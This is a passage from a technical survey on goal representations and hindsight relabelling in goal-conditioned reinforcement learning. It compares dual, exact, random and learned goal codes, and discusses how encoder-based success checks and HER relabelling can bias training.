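| BYOL-γ | 19 | 30 | 22 |
| Dual | 41 | 39 | 23 |

The dual code had the best average with every algorithm, though it tied with TRA under GCFBC. Under GCIVL and CRL, almost all of its advantage over raw goals came from the five robot-arm manipulation tasks. With GCIVL, the dual code averaged 50% on these tasks, compared with 30% for raw goals, but on the eight locomotion tasks it averaged 36%, compared with 37% for raw goals. With CRL, the dual code raised the manipulation average from 11% to 27% and left the locomotion average at 46%.

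### VIP as a policy input

VIP's code performed very differently with different algorithms on the same task, so its 9% isn't strong evidence that a code designed for measuring distance makes a bad policy input. In a medium-sized maze where the agent is a moving point, the code scored 0% with GCIVL but 55% with CRL, the best result of any code with that algorithm. An agent can't reach its goals 55% of the time with a code that fails to identify them, so VIP's code must have contained enough information, and the failure must have come from combining it with GCIVL.

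A second comparison shows that measuring distance with a norm, as VIP does, can't account for most of the gap between 9% and 41%. Park and colleagues trained a version of their own code with the distance $\lVert \varphi(s) - \varphi(g) \rVert$ in place of the inner product, keeping their own training method. This version averaged 38%, compared with 42% for the inner product in the same set of runs, and it scored 73% in the maze where VIP scored 0%. The norm does seem to reduce success somewhat, most clearly on a task with a single cube, where the success rate was 66% instead of 90%. Other possible explanations for the gap include VIP's loss function and the scale of its vectors, but no experiment separates them.

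TRA's 15% also depends on how the algorithm uses the goal embedding. In its own experiments on *OGBench*, *Temporal Representation Alignment* uses the policy's imitation loss to train the encoders as well. Park and colleagues tried both freezing the embedding and training it with the policy's loss, and kept the better option for each algorithm. They froze it for GCIVL and CRL but trained it with the imitation loss for GCFBC, where TRA tied for first place.

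### When the network matters more than the code

Seven further tasks used camera images instead of the lists of numbers. The dual code matched or beat every other code on five of them. On the other two, both button puzzles, all five learned codes scored 0%, while raw goal images scored 22% and 65%.

Park and colleagues suspected that the failures came from how the network received the images. A policy that takes raw images can stack the current image and the goal image and process them together from its first layer, which makes it easy to compare the same button in both. A policy that takes a goal code has to process the two images separately and combine the results later. When Park and colleagues made the raw-image policy process the images separately, its success on both puzzles also fell to 0%, so even a perfect goal code might have failed there.

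The choice of value function also matters. Training the policy directly on the value function used to learn the dual code usually made the policy worse. Park and colleagues point out that a goal code for a maze only has to capture a position, whereas control requires every joint angle. Direct training helped only in antmaze-large, a large maze with the four-legged robot. Sakib and colleagues later found that the content of the goal code hardly mattered in that maze.

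### Exact distances, corrupted distances and random numbers

A learned code may do no better than another because both are inaccurate. Sakib and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the ideal code directly. They divided each maze into small cells, chose up to 256 recorded states as landmarks, and used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest path from every landmark to every cell. The code for a goal is the list of its distances from the landmarks:

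$$\varphi(g) = \big[ d(a_1, g), \dots, d(a_K, g) \big]$$

The exact code is the dual representation reduced to a finite list of exact distances. It was compared with the learned dual code in nine combinations of maze and algorithm, using GCIVL and CRL. The two codes were statistically indistinguishable in six combinations. The exact code was better in two, by 6.4 and 19.5 points, and the learned code was better in one, by 8.2 points. Across the five mazes with GCIVL, the exact code averaged 48% and the learned code 51%.

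Perhaps the learned code was already accurate enough. To check, they damaged the exact code in steps by adding fixed random errors, either to all distances or only to the longest quarter. They measured how much distance information survived by estimating the distance from a state $s$ to the goal as the shortest route through any landmark:

$$\hat{d}(s,g) = \min_i \big[ d(a_i, s) + \varphi_i(g) \big]$$

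If a landmark lies 3 steps from the agent and 5 steps from the goal, the route through it takes 8 steps. If an error changes the 5 in the goal's code to 1, the estimated length of the route drops to 4.

A more common test is to train a separate network to predict distances from the code. Sakib and colleagues found this test useless here, because the network scored at least 0.997 even on an arbitrary scrambling of the goal's coordinates. Any code that identifies a place in a fixed maze determines every distance to that place, and a flexible network can learn those distances itself.

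The heaviest damage to the long distances kept nearby goals in almost perfect order but partly reversed the order of distant ones, with a correlation of −0.41 between estimated and true distance. With this damage, success on antmaze-large was 6.4 points lower with GCIVL and 5.1 points lower with CRL. For all sixteen combinations of damage and algorithm on antmaze-large, average success was within 7.6 points of the undamaged code's, and no difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

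Finally, Sakib and colleagues gave each cell its own fixed list of random numbers. Distances estimated from this code had a rank correlation of 0.004 with the true distances. The table shows success on antmaze-large with GCIVL, and the standard deviation across training runs where they report it.

| Goal code | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw goal | 15.7 |
| Exact distances | 30.0 ± 8.0 |
| Learned dual code | 32.2 ± 8.9 |
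| Random numbers | 31.9 ± 2.4 |

The random code worked as well as the exact one and about twice as well as the raw goal. Changing the goal code can therefore affect performance in this maze, even though the distances in the code make no difference. A likely reason is that only two of the raw goal's 29 numbers give the position, whereas the other codes depend only on the position.

The usual weakness of random codes is that an agent can't interpret one it has never seen. That weakness probably didn't show up in this maze. The table of codes covers only 736 cells, and the recorded walks supply goals from all over the maze, so the agent had probably trained on the codes used in the test.

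### The same code on the state side

When Sakib and colleagues added a random code for the agent's current cell to the state input, success on antmaze-large was 39.6 points higher than when the same kind of code described the goal. Exact distances helped less than random codes here, and corrupting the distances improved the result. With CRL, adding the exact code to the state raised success from 80.8% to 89.9% on a maze where making the goal code exact had made no measurable difference.

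These cell codes require a map. A version that needs no map passes the robot's two coordinates through 128 fixed sine waves and 128 cosine waves with random directions and wavelengths, then adds the results, called *random Fourier features*, to the state. With the learned goal code, these features raised success from 32.2% to 83.9%. They roughly doubled success on a medium-sized humanoid maze.

Sakib and colleagues say the features work by making different positions easier for the network to tell apart, but the exact mechanism is unknown. Doubling the width of the policy network changed nothing. Putting the two coordinates on the same scale as the other inputs lowered success to 7.1%, so the original scale wasn't limiting performance. The longest waves they tried, about eight cells long, worked best. These waves give neighboring cells similar values but still separate distant ones.

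The learned goal code still helped when the agent had the Fourier features. With raw goals and these features, the agent succeeded 71.0% of the time, and the learned code raised this by 12.9 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.9). This is one of the clearest effects of changing the goal input in the study. It doesn't prove that the policy used distances, because even the random code beat raw goals by about 16 points without the features.

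One result does suggest that the quality of the distances can matter. In the experiments above, the network received the state and the goal code side by side. Sakib and colleagues also tried *cross-attention*, in which the network weights each landmark's entry in the goal code according to the current state. With this change in both the policy and the value network, success with exact distances rose from 30.0% to 63.2%, while success with the learned code rose only from 32.2% to 36.1%. The network gave the most weight to landmarks near the goal wherever the agent was, so it wasn't computing shortest paths. The insensitivity to distances was therefore found in a common kind of network and may not hold for others.

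### How far the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues found that a better goal code helps, while Sakib and colleagues found that it hardly matters, but much of this conflict disappears when the results are separated by task. Sakib and colleagues tested their exact, damaged and random codes only in mazes. Park and colleagues' earlier study also found no average advantage for the dual code over raw goals on locomotion tasks with GCIVL or CRL. Their gains came from manipulation tasks, where the exact code would be much harder to compute because a state includes the positions of several objects.

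The newer study is also too small to establish that distances have no effect. Its main comparisons on antmaze-large use five to eight training runs per setting, and some of the others use two. The 95% interval for the difference between exact and random codes runs from −4.9 to 8.8 points. Sakib and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences of up to five points as negligible, and they acknowledge that several of their intervals extend further. In a large point maze with CRL, the damaged codes scored between 14.7% and 31.5%, compared with 43.0% for the intact code. Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from this maze because its results were the most variable in the study and each damaged code had only two runs.

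Both studies train on fixed data that contain recorded routes to goals throughout the maze. An agent that explores has to act on goals for which it has little experience, and the structure of the code could matter more there. The learned code also deserves more credit than it has received for coming within a few points of the exact code without access to a map.

The state-side results are a reason to reconsider the light-switching puzzle that Park and colleagues used to demonstrate exact distances. They gave the agent a list of 64 distances for the goal and another list for its current state. Replacing both inputs with these lists made learning much faster, but we can't tell from this experiment which replacement was responsible.

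### Goals that need more than a name

An arbitrary label works in a maze because the same label always refers to the same place. Early experiments with a handful of goals are consistent with this. In a small test in VizDoom, a research environment based on the game *Doom*, *ACTRCE* (2019) found that an agent could learn as well from one-hot labels as from two encodings of written instructions. Inside the network, the instructions clustered by color and shape, while the one-hot labels were almost unrelated. *Pre-trained Word Embeddings for Goal-conditional Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise found that word embeddings did not perform significantly worse than one-hot labels when an agent had four goals to learn.

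A label is less useful as a goal input if the object it names keeps moving. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms to reach one of several everyday objects scattered over a table, using a camera near the gripper. When they compared goal inputs, they gave every agent the same reward, based on the true distance between gripper and target. The agents learned poorly within 300,000 steps if the goal was a one-hot label, an embedding of the object's name or a close-up picture of it, but learned well if the goal was the object's position in space or a mask that marked the object in the current camera image.

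The one-hot label identifies which object to reach, but the agent still has to learn what that object looks like and find it on the table. The position and the mask already give the object's location. They also work for new objects, whereas the agent can't interpret a one-hot label for an object that never appeared in training. With masks, the trained arms reached their targets in 99.9% of trials on average, both for the 15 objects used in training and for five new ones.

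### A code that measures progress but can't direct

Manipulation tasks provide evidence of the opposite failure, in which a goal code is accurate enough for values but not for choosing actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park et al., 2026) explains this failure with an agent that can move one step left or right on a number line. Suppose its goal input is $|s - g|$, the number of steps left to the goal. This number determines the optimal value exactly, and its negative would be an excellent reward. But a policy with no other information about the goal can't determine which way to move, because a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right both give the input 1.

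This code depends on the state as well as the goal. The ideal dual representation avoids this problem because it depends only on the goal, but some practical systems compute their goal codes from both. One is HIQL, a two-level method in which an upper policy chooses a nearby subgoal and a lower policy tries to reach it. HIQL trains the code through its value function and then uses it for both policies.

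Hyeon and colleagues measured the loss exactly in a small grid world where an agent moves two cubes. They calculated how much the goal could still reveal about the best action to someone who already knew the state and the code:

$$\Delta_A = I(A; G \mid S, Z)$$

Here $A$ is the optimal action, $G$ the goal, $S$ the state and $Z$ the code, and $I$ measures shared information. If $\Delta_A$ is zero, the code has kept everything the policy needs. Across many codes, success correlated much more closely with the information kept about the optimal action than with the information kept about the optimal value, calculated the same way. A code containing only the directions to the target tended to succeed without the distance, while a code consisting of the exact value often failed.

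On *OGBench*, they then replaced HIQL's goal embedding with one trained using the lower policy's imitation loss. The table gives the resulting success rates in percent.

| Task | Code trained on values | Code trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 |
| Everyday objects | 56 | 78 |
| Cubes, from images | 5 | 53 |
| Everyday objects, from images | 23 | 53 |

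These differences are much larger than those Sakib and colleagues found between goal codes in their mazes, but the experiment changes two things at once, because the code is both the lower policy's input and the upper policy's prediction target. Raw subgoals contain all the information, yet they scored only 27% with two cubes and 23% with three, probably because the upper policy had trouble predicting so many details.

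A separate test on the cube tasks removed the upper policy and supplied correct subgoals from a planner. The lower policy still did much better with the code trained on actions. The value function's estimates rose reliably along good routes to the goal, so the value function did not cause the gap. An embedding can therefore come from a value function that tracks progress well and still direct the policy poorly.

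### One embedding derived from actions

Actions can also be the source of a distance. Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, started with a policy that could already reach goals in a small area, and defined two goals as close if the policy acts similarly when pursuing them:

$$D(g_1, g_2) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,\Vert\, \pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\Vert\, \pi_1) \big]$$

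In this formula, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policy's action probabilities in state $s$ for the two goals, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. An encoder is then trained so that the straight-line distance between the two goals' codes matches $D$.

In the nine-cell corridor, this distance would measure progress. For any two goal cells, the agent takes the same action outside the stretch between them and opposite actions inside it, so a longer stretch means more cells where the actions differ. However, the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way door.

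Ghosh and colleagues used the resulting embedding for three purposes, the first of which was to add guidance to a reward. A wheeled robot and a four-legged one had learned to reach goals in a square 2 meters wide and now had to reach them in a square 8 meters wide. The new reward combined a bonus for arrival with a penalty for the distance between the embeddings of the current state and the goal. The robots learned faster than with distances from an autoencoder or from networks that predict the next state or the last action, and about as fast as with a hand-written penalty based on the robot's true position. The penalty isn't a difference of potentials, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

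In the second experiment, the embedding replaced the description of the robot's state. The four-legged robot had to reach a target while avoiding a danger zone. After 100 rounds of training, it succeeded most of the time, whereas with the next-best input it reached the target in only 5% of attempts. A better description of the current state also made a large difference in the later maze experiments.

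In the third use, an upper policy chose points in the embedding space as goals, and a lower policy tried to reach the corresponding states, on tasks such as visiting 50 waypoints in order. This worked better than choosing goals as raw states or in the other embedding spaces. But a separate network converted each point back into a full state before the lower policy received it, so the lower policy never took the embedding as its goal input.

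The results show that one embedding can be useful for several tasks, but they don't cover using the same embedding both to direct a policy and to compute its reward. Ghosh and colleagues chose the length of each embedding based on its performance in the reward experiment. Their method needs a competent goal-reaching policy to start with, so it can only extend skills the agent already has.

### Random codes as a reward

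In Sakib and colleagues' maze experiments, a policy with the usual kind of network used little information about the goal beyond which goal it was. Neither they nor Park and colleagues used a random code to compute the reward, so the claim that such a code would work badly for this purpose is inferred from the mathematics.

Suppose the reward in antmaze-large is minus the distance between the random code of the agent's cell and that of the goal cell. Each code has 256 entries drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, so two different codes are typically about $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6, apart, however near the cells are. The reward would therefore not indicate whether the agent was getting closer to the goal.

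It would also rank some wrong cells above others by chance. Among the 735 cells other than the goal, the closest code would be about 20 away from the goal's. With the discount of 0.99 that Sakib and colleagues used in this maze, an agent that stayed in the cell with that code forever would receive a total penalty of 2,000. Walking from there to a goal 100 steps away gives a total penalty of about 1,430, so the agent should go. If the goal is 250 steps away, the penalty for walking is about 2,080, and the best policy is to stay.

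Shorter codes would be worse, because with two random numbers per cell, an average of about two wrong cells would have codes within 0.1 of the goal's, and an agent could stand in one of them almost without penalty. Lists of exact distances to landmarks don't have this problem if training compares two lists by their largest difference, which is close to the true number of steps when there are enough landmarks. The exact and random codes worked equally well as inputs, so training one agent with rewards computed from each, and scoring both agents by true position, would test the inference directly.

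## Hindsight experience replay: how reached outcomes become training goals

Hindsight experience replay (HER) stores an episode a second time, replacing the original goal with an outcome the agent reached, so that failed episodes supply examples of success. How useful these examples are depends on how the code checks whether a state satisfies a goal, and many systems use the encoder for that check.

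### From a failed episode to a successful one

Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal $g$ by a yes-or-no condition $f_g(s)$, which is 1 if state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. They also need a map $m(s)$ from each state to a goal that it satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$. For a robot pushing a box, $f_g$ checks whether the box is close enough to the target position, and $m$ looks up where the box is now. Training then repeats five steps:

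1. The agent receives a goal $g$ and acts for one episode.
2. The code stores each transition with $g$ and a reward of 0 if the new state satisfies $g$, or −1 if it doesn't.
3. It chooses one or more states from the episode and uses $m$ to turn each into a substitute goal $g'$.
4. It stores the transitions again with $g'$ in place of $g$, and recomputes the reward with $f_{g'}$.
5. An off-policy algorithm trains the networks on random samples from the buffer, which contains both the original and the relabelled records.

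The first test is a bit-flipping game. The state is a row of $n$ bits, and each action flips one of them. The agent has $n$ steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. Suppose a four-bit episode starts at 0000 with the goal 1111, and an untrained agent flips bits 1, 3, 1 and 4.

| State before | Bit flipped | State after | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
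| 0000 | 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 1000 | 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| 0010 | 4 | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the rewards don't distinguish a good flip from a bad one. With the final row, 0011, as the goal, the last flip gets a reward of 0, and Q-learning can work backwards from it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct values of the last three flips for this goal are −1.9, −1 and 0. The first flip was a mistake for this goal because bit 1 should have stayed at 0. Its correct value is −2.71, whereas flipping bit 3 instead has a value of −1. Relabelling therefore doesn't force the agent to copy the whole episode, including the detour.

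A standard Q-learning network solved the game for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. A row of 13 bits has 8,192 possible states, but a row of 50 has about a thousand trillion, so the network must have learned something that applies to goals it had never reached. It probably learned to flip any bit that differs from the goal.

That rule is easy to learn because the goal input consists of the target bits themselves. If every row had an arbitrary label instead, practice at reaching 0011 would not help with 1111. A reviewer of the paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues argued that HER suits goal spaces where a solution for one goal carries over to nearby goals, and that one-hot labels would allow less transfer. So the choice of goal input matters more for HER than it did in the maze experiments, where random codes worked because the data already covered the whole maze.

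### Robot tasks and the choice of outcomes

The robot tasks were the pushing, sliding and lifting described earlier, with a looser tolerance of 20 cm for sliding. The learning algorithm solved all three almost perfectly with HER and none without it. Replacing HER with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states produced some progress, but only on sliding.

The agent rarely grasped the box by chance, so half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

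HER also helped when every episode had the same goal. Learning was even faster when the goals varied, so *Hindsight Experience Replay* recommends training on many goals even if only one matters. The reviewer objected that the two experiments measured success on different goals, and that the single goal might have been unusually hard.

They compared four ways of choosing substitute goals:

- *Final* takes the last state of the episode.
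- *Future* takes $k$ random states that come later in the same episode than the transition.
- *Episode* takes $k$ random states from anywhere in the same episode.
- *Random* takes $k$ random states from all of training so far.

Every strategy except *random* solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly. Only *future* did so for sliding, and it worked best with $k$ at 4 or 8. An action is more likely to have helped bring about a later state in its own episode than a state from another episode. Performance fell for $k$ above 8, when fewer than one record in nine still had its original goal.

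The lifting policy also ran on a real robot, with a separate network estimating the box's position from camera images. It succeeded in two of five attempts. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in all five. Five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, but the first result illustrates how a policy trained on exact positions can fail with estimated ones.

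### Why the substitution is legitimate

For a relabelled transition, Q-learning moves $Q(s,a,g')$ towards

$$r(s', g') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g')$$

The original goal $g$ doesn't appear in this expression, and it had no effect on how the environment responded to the action. The relabelled record is therefore an example of what action $a$ does in state $s$, scored for goal $g'$, whether or not the agent was trying to reach $g'$.

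This argument covers any single transition with any goal chosen in advance. HER chooses the goal based on the outcome, which can distort the averages when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose pulling a lever sends the agent to one of ten rooms at random and locks it in. The agent pulls the lever 1,000 times, with its goals spread evenly over the rooms. About 100 pulls have room 3 as their original goal, and 10 of these succeed. About 100 pulls end in room 3, and if HER stores each of them four times with room 3 as the goal, all 400 copies are successes. The buffer then contains 410 successes in 500 attempts to reach room 3 with the lever, or 82%, although the true rate is 10%.

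With a reward of 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.9$, the lever appears to be worth 0.74. A reliable five-step walk to room 3 is worth only 0.59, so the agent would pull the lever and usually end up locked in the wrong room.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that HER overestimates an action of this kind for every goal, and their test agent learned to always choose it. They also prove that HER is unbiased if actions have deterministic outcomes and every goal is reachable from every starting state. Simulated robot arms come close to meeting these conditions, which probably explains why HER works so well on them. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by weighting the records, and achieved higher success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes.

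### Replacing the condition with an embedding

When goals are photographs, usually nobody can write $f_g$ by hand. An encoder $e$ can replace it by counting a state as a success if

$$\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for some threshold $\varepsilon$. The map $m$ becomes trivial, because each state's own photograph can serve as its goal. HER's requirement that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$ then holds for every possible encoder, since the distance from $e(s)$ to itself is zero. It would hold even for an encoder that gave every photograph the same vector.

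When the functions are written by hand, a mismatch between them can reveal a mistake. For example, if $m$ mistakenly returned the gripper's position while $f_g$ checked the box's position, many relabelled episodes would contain no success, and the programmer might notice. With an encoder, the relabelled goal matches the state it came from no matter how much information the encoder has discarded, so relabelled successes can't reveal the encoder's errors.

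Suppose a camera films a robot arm and a coin on a table. The coin covers so few pixels that the encoder returns only the arm's position in centimeters. The goal photograph shows both the arm and the coin at 30 cm. The arm moves from 0 to 30 cm without touching the coin, which stays at 12 cm. The table lists the final state's score for each of three goals.

| Source of the goal | Arm and coin in the goal | True coin error | Distance between codes |
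|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 30 and 30 | 18 cm | 0 |
| Final state of this episode | 30 and 12 | 0 cm | 0 |
| Another episode | 30 and 5 | 7 cm | 0 |

The relabelled success in the second row is real, since the coin is exactly in the position the new goal specifies. The errors are in the other two rows, where the agent receives the highest possible reward with the coin in the wrong place. Relabelled successes like the one in the second row would not reveal these errors, however many were collected. Detecting them requires either two photographs known to differ in the coin's position or a measurement of the coin's position after an attempt at the original goal.

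Using the same encoder for the networks' inputs makes the problem even harder to detect. Suppose the reward came from the coin's true position, but the networks still received the codes. For the arm's last move, the buffer would contain a reward of −1 with the original goal and a reward of 0 with the relabelled one, although both goals have the code 30. The value network could at best predict −0.5, and the persistent error would be a sign that the code was missing something. If the reward also comes from the codes, it is 0 in both records, so the network can fit the data perfectly and the training curves don't reveal the problem.

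### How much harm false successes do

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, measured how wrong rewards affect an agent that uses relabelling. They trained a simulated arm to reach a point and randomly corrupted its yes-or-no reward, turning successes into failures in some runs and failures into successes in others. The agent still learned when a very large share of its successes counted as failures, but its performance dropped sharply as false successes became more common. A missed success merely slows learning, provided the agent is rewarded on other occasions, whereas a false success trains it to return to the wrong state.

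An encoder's false successes may be worse than these random ones. The encoder that ignores the coin makes the same mistake every time, so the agent can learn to exploit it. Lin and colleagues warn that a learned embedding may be wrong in some situations and that an agent can take advantage of those errors.

To fix this, they count a success only if the camera image is identical to the goal image. In practice this never happens with an original goal, so all positive rewards come from relabelling. In 45% of training samples, they replace the goal with the next image, which guarantees a success. In another 45% they use a later image from the episode, and in the other 10% they keep the original goal.

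This reward never counts one coin position as another if the difference is visible in the camera image. But it rejects many real successes, such as the same scene in slightly different light. To reduce these errors, the method discards transitions whose estimated value is suspiciously high. With rewards of 0 and −1, the value is at most −1 when the agent still has a step to go, so an estimate well above −1 suggests that the agent has already reached the goal. Even without a learned distance, relabelling with this method performed about as well as a method with access to the true state, and it taught a robot to arrange a rope from camera and depth images.

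### Thresholds and imagined goals

Real encoders more often underweight an object than ignore it. Suppose the code contains the arm's position and 0.05 times the coin's position. The coin's error of 18 cm then adds only 0.9 to the distance. A graded reward would still favor moving the coin, but only slightly, since moving the arm from 0 to 30 changes the reward over 30 times as much. With a threshold of 1, the state already counts as a success, so the coin no longer matters here. With a threshold of 0.1, the coin has to be within 2 cm, but the arm has to be within 0.1 cm, and the agent may almost never succeed. Changing the threshold doesn't correct the relative weights, and the relabelled distance is zero whatever the threshold.

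Choosing different substitute goals can make relabelling more useful, but it doesn't test the encoder. Davchev and colleagues found that goals from the agent's own episodes worked poorly for long tasks such as plugging in a cable, because the agent became good at reaching states near the start. They took substitute goals from successful demonstrations instead. These goals keep practice close to the task, but whether the agent counts as having reached them still depends on the embedding.

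The imagined goals that Nair and colleagues mix in are usually some distance from the state the agent reached, so the agent has something to improve. But if the encoder's codes leave out the coin, so does every imagined goal drawn from them, and the agent can practice with any number of these goals without having to move the coin. A person might notice the fault by looking at pictures of the imagined goals, which an autoencoder can generate, because the coin would be missing or blurred.

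*ROLL* (2020) uses two autoencoders. One encodes the whole scene to describe the current state to the policy. The other encodes only the part of the image that shows the object, and provides both the goal vector and the reward. This prevents an arm that fills half the picture from dominating the reward when the object is as small as a coin, provided the software that cuts out the object can find it.

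### Deciding which differences count

A goal can sometimes ignore part of the scene. If the task is to move a cube, the arm's final position usually doesn't matter, and requiring it to match makes the goal needlessly hard. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, point out that a state that reaches one exact goal also reaches every looser goal that includes it. They add a list of zeros and ones to each relabelled goal to mark which entries of the state must match. The lists are random during training, and at test time a person chooses one that fits the task, such as a list that marks only the cube's position.

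They used the *OGBench* benchmark to compare this with ordinary relabelling, where every entry must match. Averaged over five learning algorithms and five manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 24.5% with ordinary relabelling to 55.0%. Agents trained from the start with only the relevant entries as goals reached 60.6%. In two mazes where the state is little more than a position, all three versions scored between 47% and 48%.

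The experiment changes both the success condition and the goal input, so it can't show how much each contributed. The lists also lowered the success rate in some cases. In a maze with a four-legged robot, it fell from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another.

These results support an early objection to HER. Another reviewer of the 2017 paper worried that HER's success came largely from choosing suitable goals, which takes insight into the task. In the original experiments, a goal was the position of the box or puck, not the full state of the robot. An encoder also discards information, but no one specifies what it should ignore. The relabelled successes are equally perfect whether it leaves out the arm, which can help, or the coin, which causes failure.

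### When one state satisfies many goals

HER also assumes that each state corresponds to one goal. Matthews and colleagues tested it in the survival game Craftax, where a single state can satisfy many goals at once, such as carrying five pieces of wood, owning a stone pickaxe and standing to the left of a furnace. The game generates a new world for every episode, so an exact state would be useless as a goal.

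They used 136 goals in a simple version of the game and 512 in the full one. They tried several forms of relabelling and settled on adding two copies of each stretch of experience, one relabelled with a random goal and the other with a random goal that the agent had achieved. This helped a Q-learning agent in the simple version, but only marginally in the full one. One likely reason is that an agent constantly achieves easy goals, such as standing next to grass, so a goal picked at random from those it has achieved is rarely hard.

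An alternative to relabelling, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), learns about all 512 goals from every transition. Its network outputs a separate set of action values for each goal, so it doesn't need a goal as input. The agent uses the values for the goal it is pursuing. Training with LEO was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, whereas relabelling each transition 512 times was 264 times slower than LEO.

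LEO did much better than HER on the full game but was often worse on easy goals, because one network had to compute the values for every goal at once. Combining it with a second network that does receive the goal gave the best results. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's. LEO learns from accidental successes roughly how to reach a goal, so the agent begins to reach it deliberately, and the second network can learn from those successes. After a billion steps, this version collected a piece of coal in 57% of attempts but never made an iron pickaxe.

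Learning about every goal also removes the bias in the lever example. Each of the 1,000 pulls would count as an attempt to reach room 3, and 100 would succeed, which gives the correct 10%. But LEO needs a finite list of goals and a reliable check for each one. In continuous mazes, where the goals had to be rounded to a grid, it beat HER in a small maze and did about as well in a larger one.

Written instructions are another kind of goal that many states can satisfy. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot's failed attempts at a difficult instruction with tasks that the attempts did accomplish, and trains on the relabelled attempts while the robot continues to practice. The map from outcomes to goals has to produce a correct description. The relabelled success would be false if the description were "the coin is on the plate" when the coin was beside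 the plate. But a person can check a sentence against a video more easily than a vector.

### Learning more from the same episodes

Ordinary HER trains the agent on outcomes it reached but offers little direct help with the original goal. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to the policy's training objective. The first encourages the policy to repeat recorded actions when the goal is an outcome those actions led to. The second pulls the policy for the original goal towards a mixture of the actions that a slightly older copy of the policy would take to reach each outcome along the episode.

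The second term relies on intermediate outcomes helping the agent reach other goals. Lei and colleagues assume that other goals are about equally reachable from all states that satisfy the same goal. This is often reasonable, but a puck at rest and a puck sliding past the same point satisfy the same position goal even though they will end up in different places.

The table gives average success rates in percent over five training runs. DDPG is the learning algorithm Andrychowicz and colleagues used, and SAC is the one GCHR builds on.

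| Task | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | 10.2 | 9.4 | 60.5 |
| Picking up a box | 15.3 | 10.8 | 35.4 |
| Reaching with a robot hand's fingers | 23.4 | 17.6 | 75.5 |

For pushing, these numbers probably reflect how fast each method learns more than how well it can eventually perform. Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved a similar task almost perfectly with HER, and GCHR reached 99.5% after full training. GCHR learned faster, needing about 4,000 training samples to reach 45% success at pushing, compared with over 6,000 for DDPG with HER. GCHR still struggled to rotate a block about several axes.

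Lei and colleagues removed each term in turn and found that the stepping-stone term contributed more than the imitation term. They also added random noise to the robot's actions in the pushing task. GCHR was the most robust, while methods that rely only on imitating relabelled episodes were highly sensitive to the noise. Lei and colleagues suggest that these methods are too optimistic when success is partly luck, because they assume deterministic outcomes.

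## Relabelling as inference: treating what happened as what was wanted

Relabelling treats an episode as if the agent had wanted the outcome it got. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers which reward or goal would best explain recorded behavior. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) proved that the best way to relabel experience, by a measure they define, is to run inverse reinforcement learning on it. HER's label is a special case of this approach.

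### The best label is a posterior

A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Suppose there are several possible tasks $\psi$, such as different goals, and let $R_\psi(\tau)$ be the total reward that the trajectory earns on task $\psi$. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning doesn't try to produce only the best trajectory. It tries to produce every trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

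$$p(\tau \mid \psi) = \frac{1}{Z(\psi)}\, D(\tau)\, e^{R_\psi(\tau)}$$

Here $D(\tau)$ is the probability that the environment responds to the recorded actions as it did, and $Z(\psi)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $p(\psi)$ is how often each task comes up, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task once the trajectory is known:

$$p(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, e^{R_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)}$$

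The factor $D(\tau)$ drops out because it is the same for every task. This posterior is the answer that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives.

Now consider a replay buffer as a collection of trajectories with task labels, distributed as $q(\tau, \psi)$. The ideal collection would follow $p(\tau, \psi) = p(\psi)\,p(\tau \mid \psi)$. The mismatch between the two, measured by the KL divergence, splits into two parts:

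$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\tau,\psi) \,\Vert\, p(\tau,\psi)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\tau) \,\Vert\, p(\tau)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\psi \mid \tau) \,\Vert\, p(\psi \mid \tau)\big)\Big]$$

Relabelling leaves the trajectories as they are, so it can't change the first part. The second part is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the labels follow the posterior of inverse reinforcement learning, so that posterior is the optimal relabelling distribution. Ordinary training reduces the same mismatch by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the trajectories.

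Keeping the original labels is one of the available choices, so posterior labels can't make the mismatch worse. This guarantee covers how well the labelled data fit the ideal collection, but it doesn't ensure that a policy trained on the data will be better.
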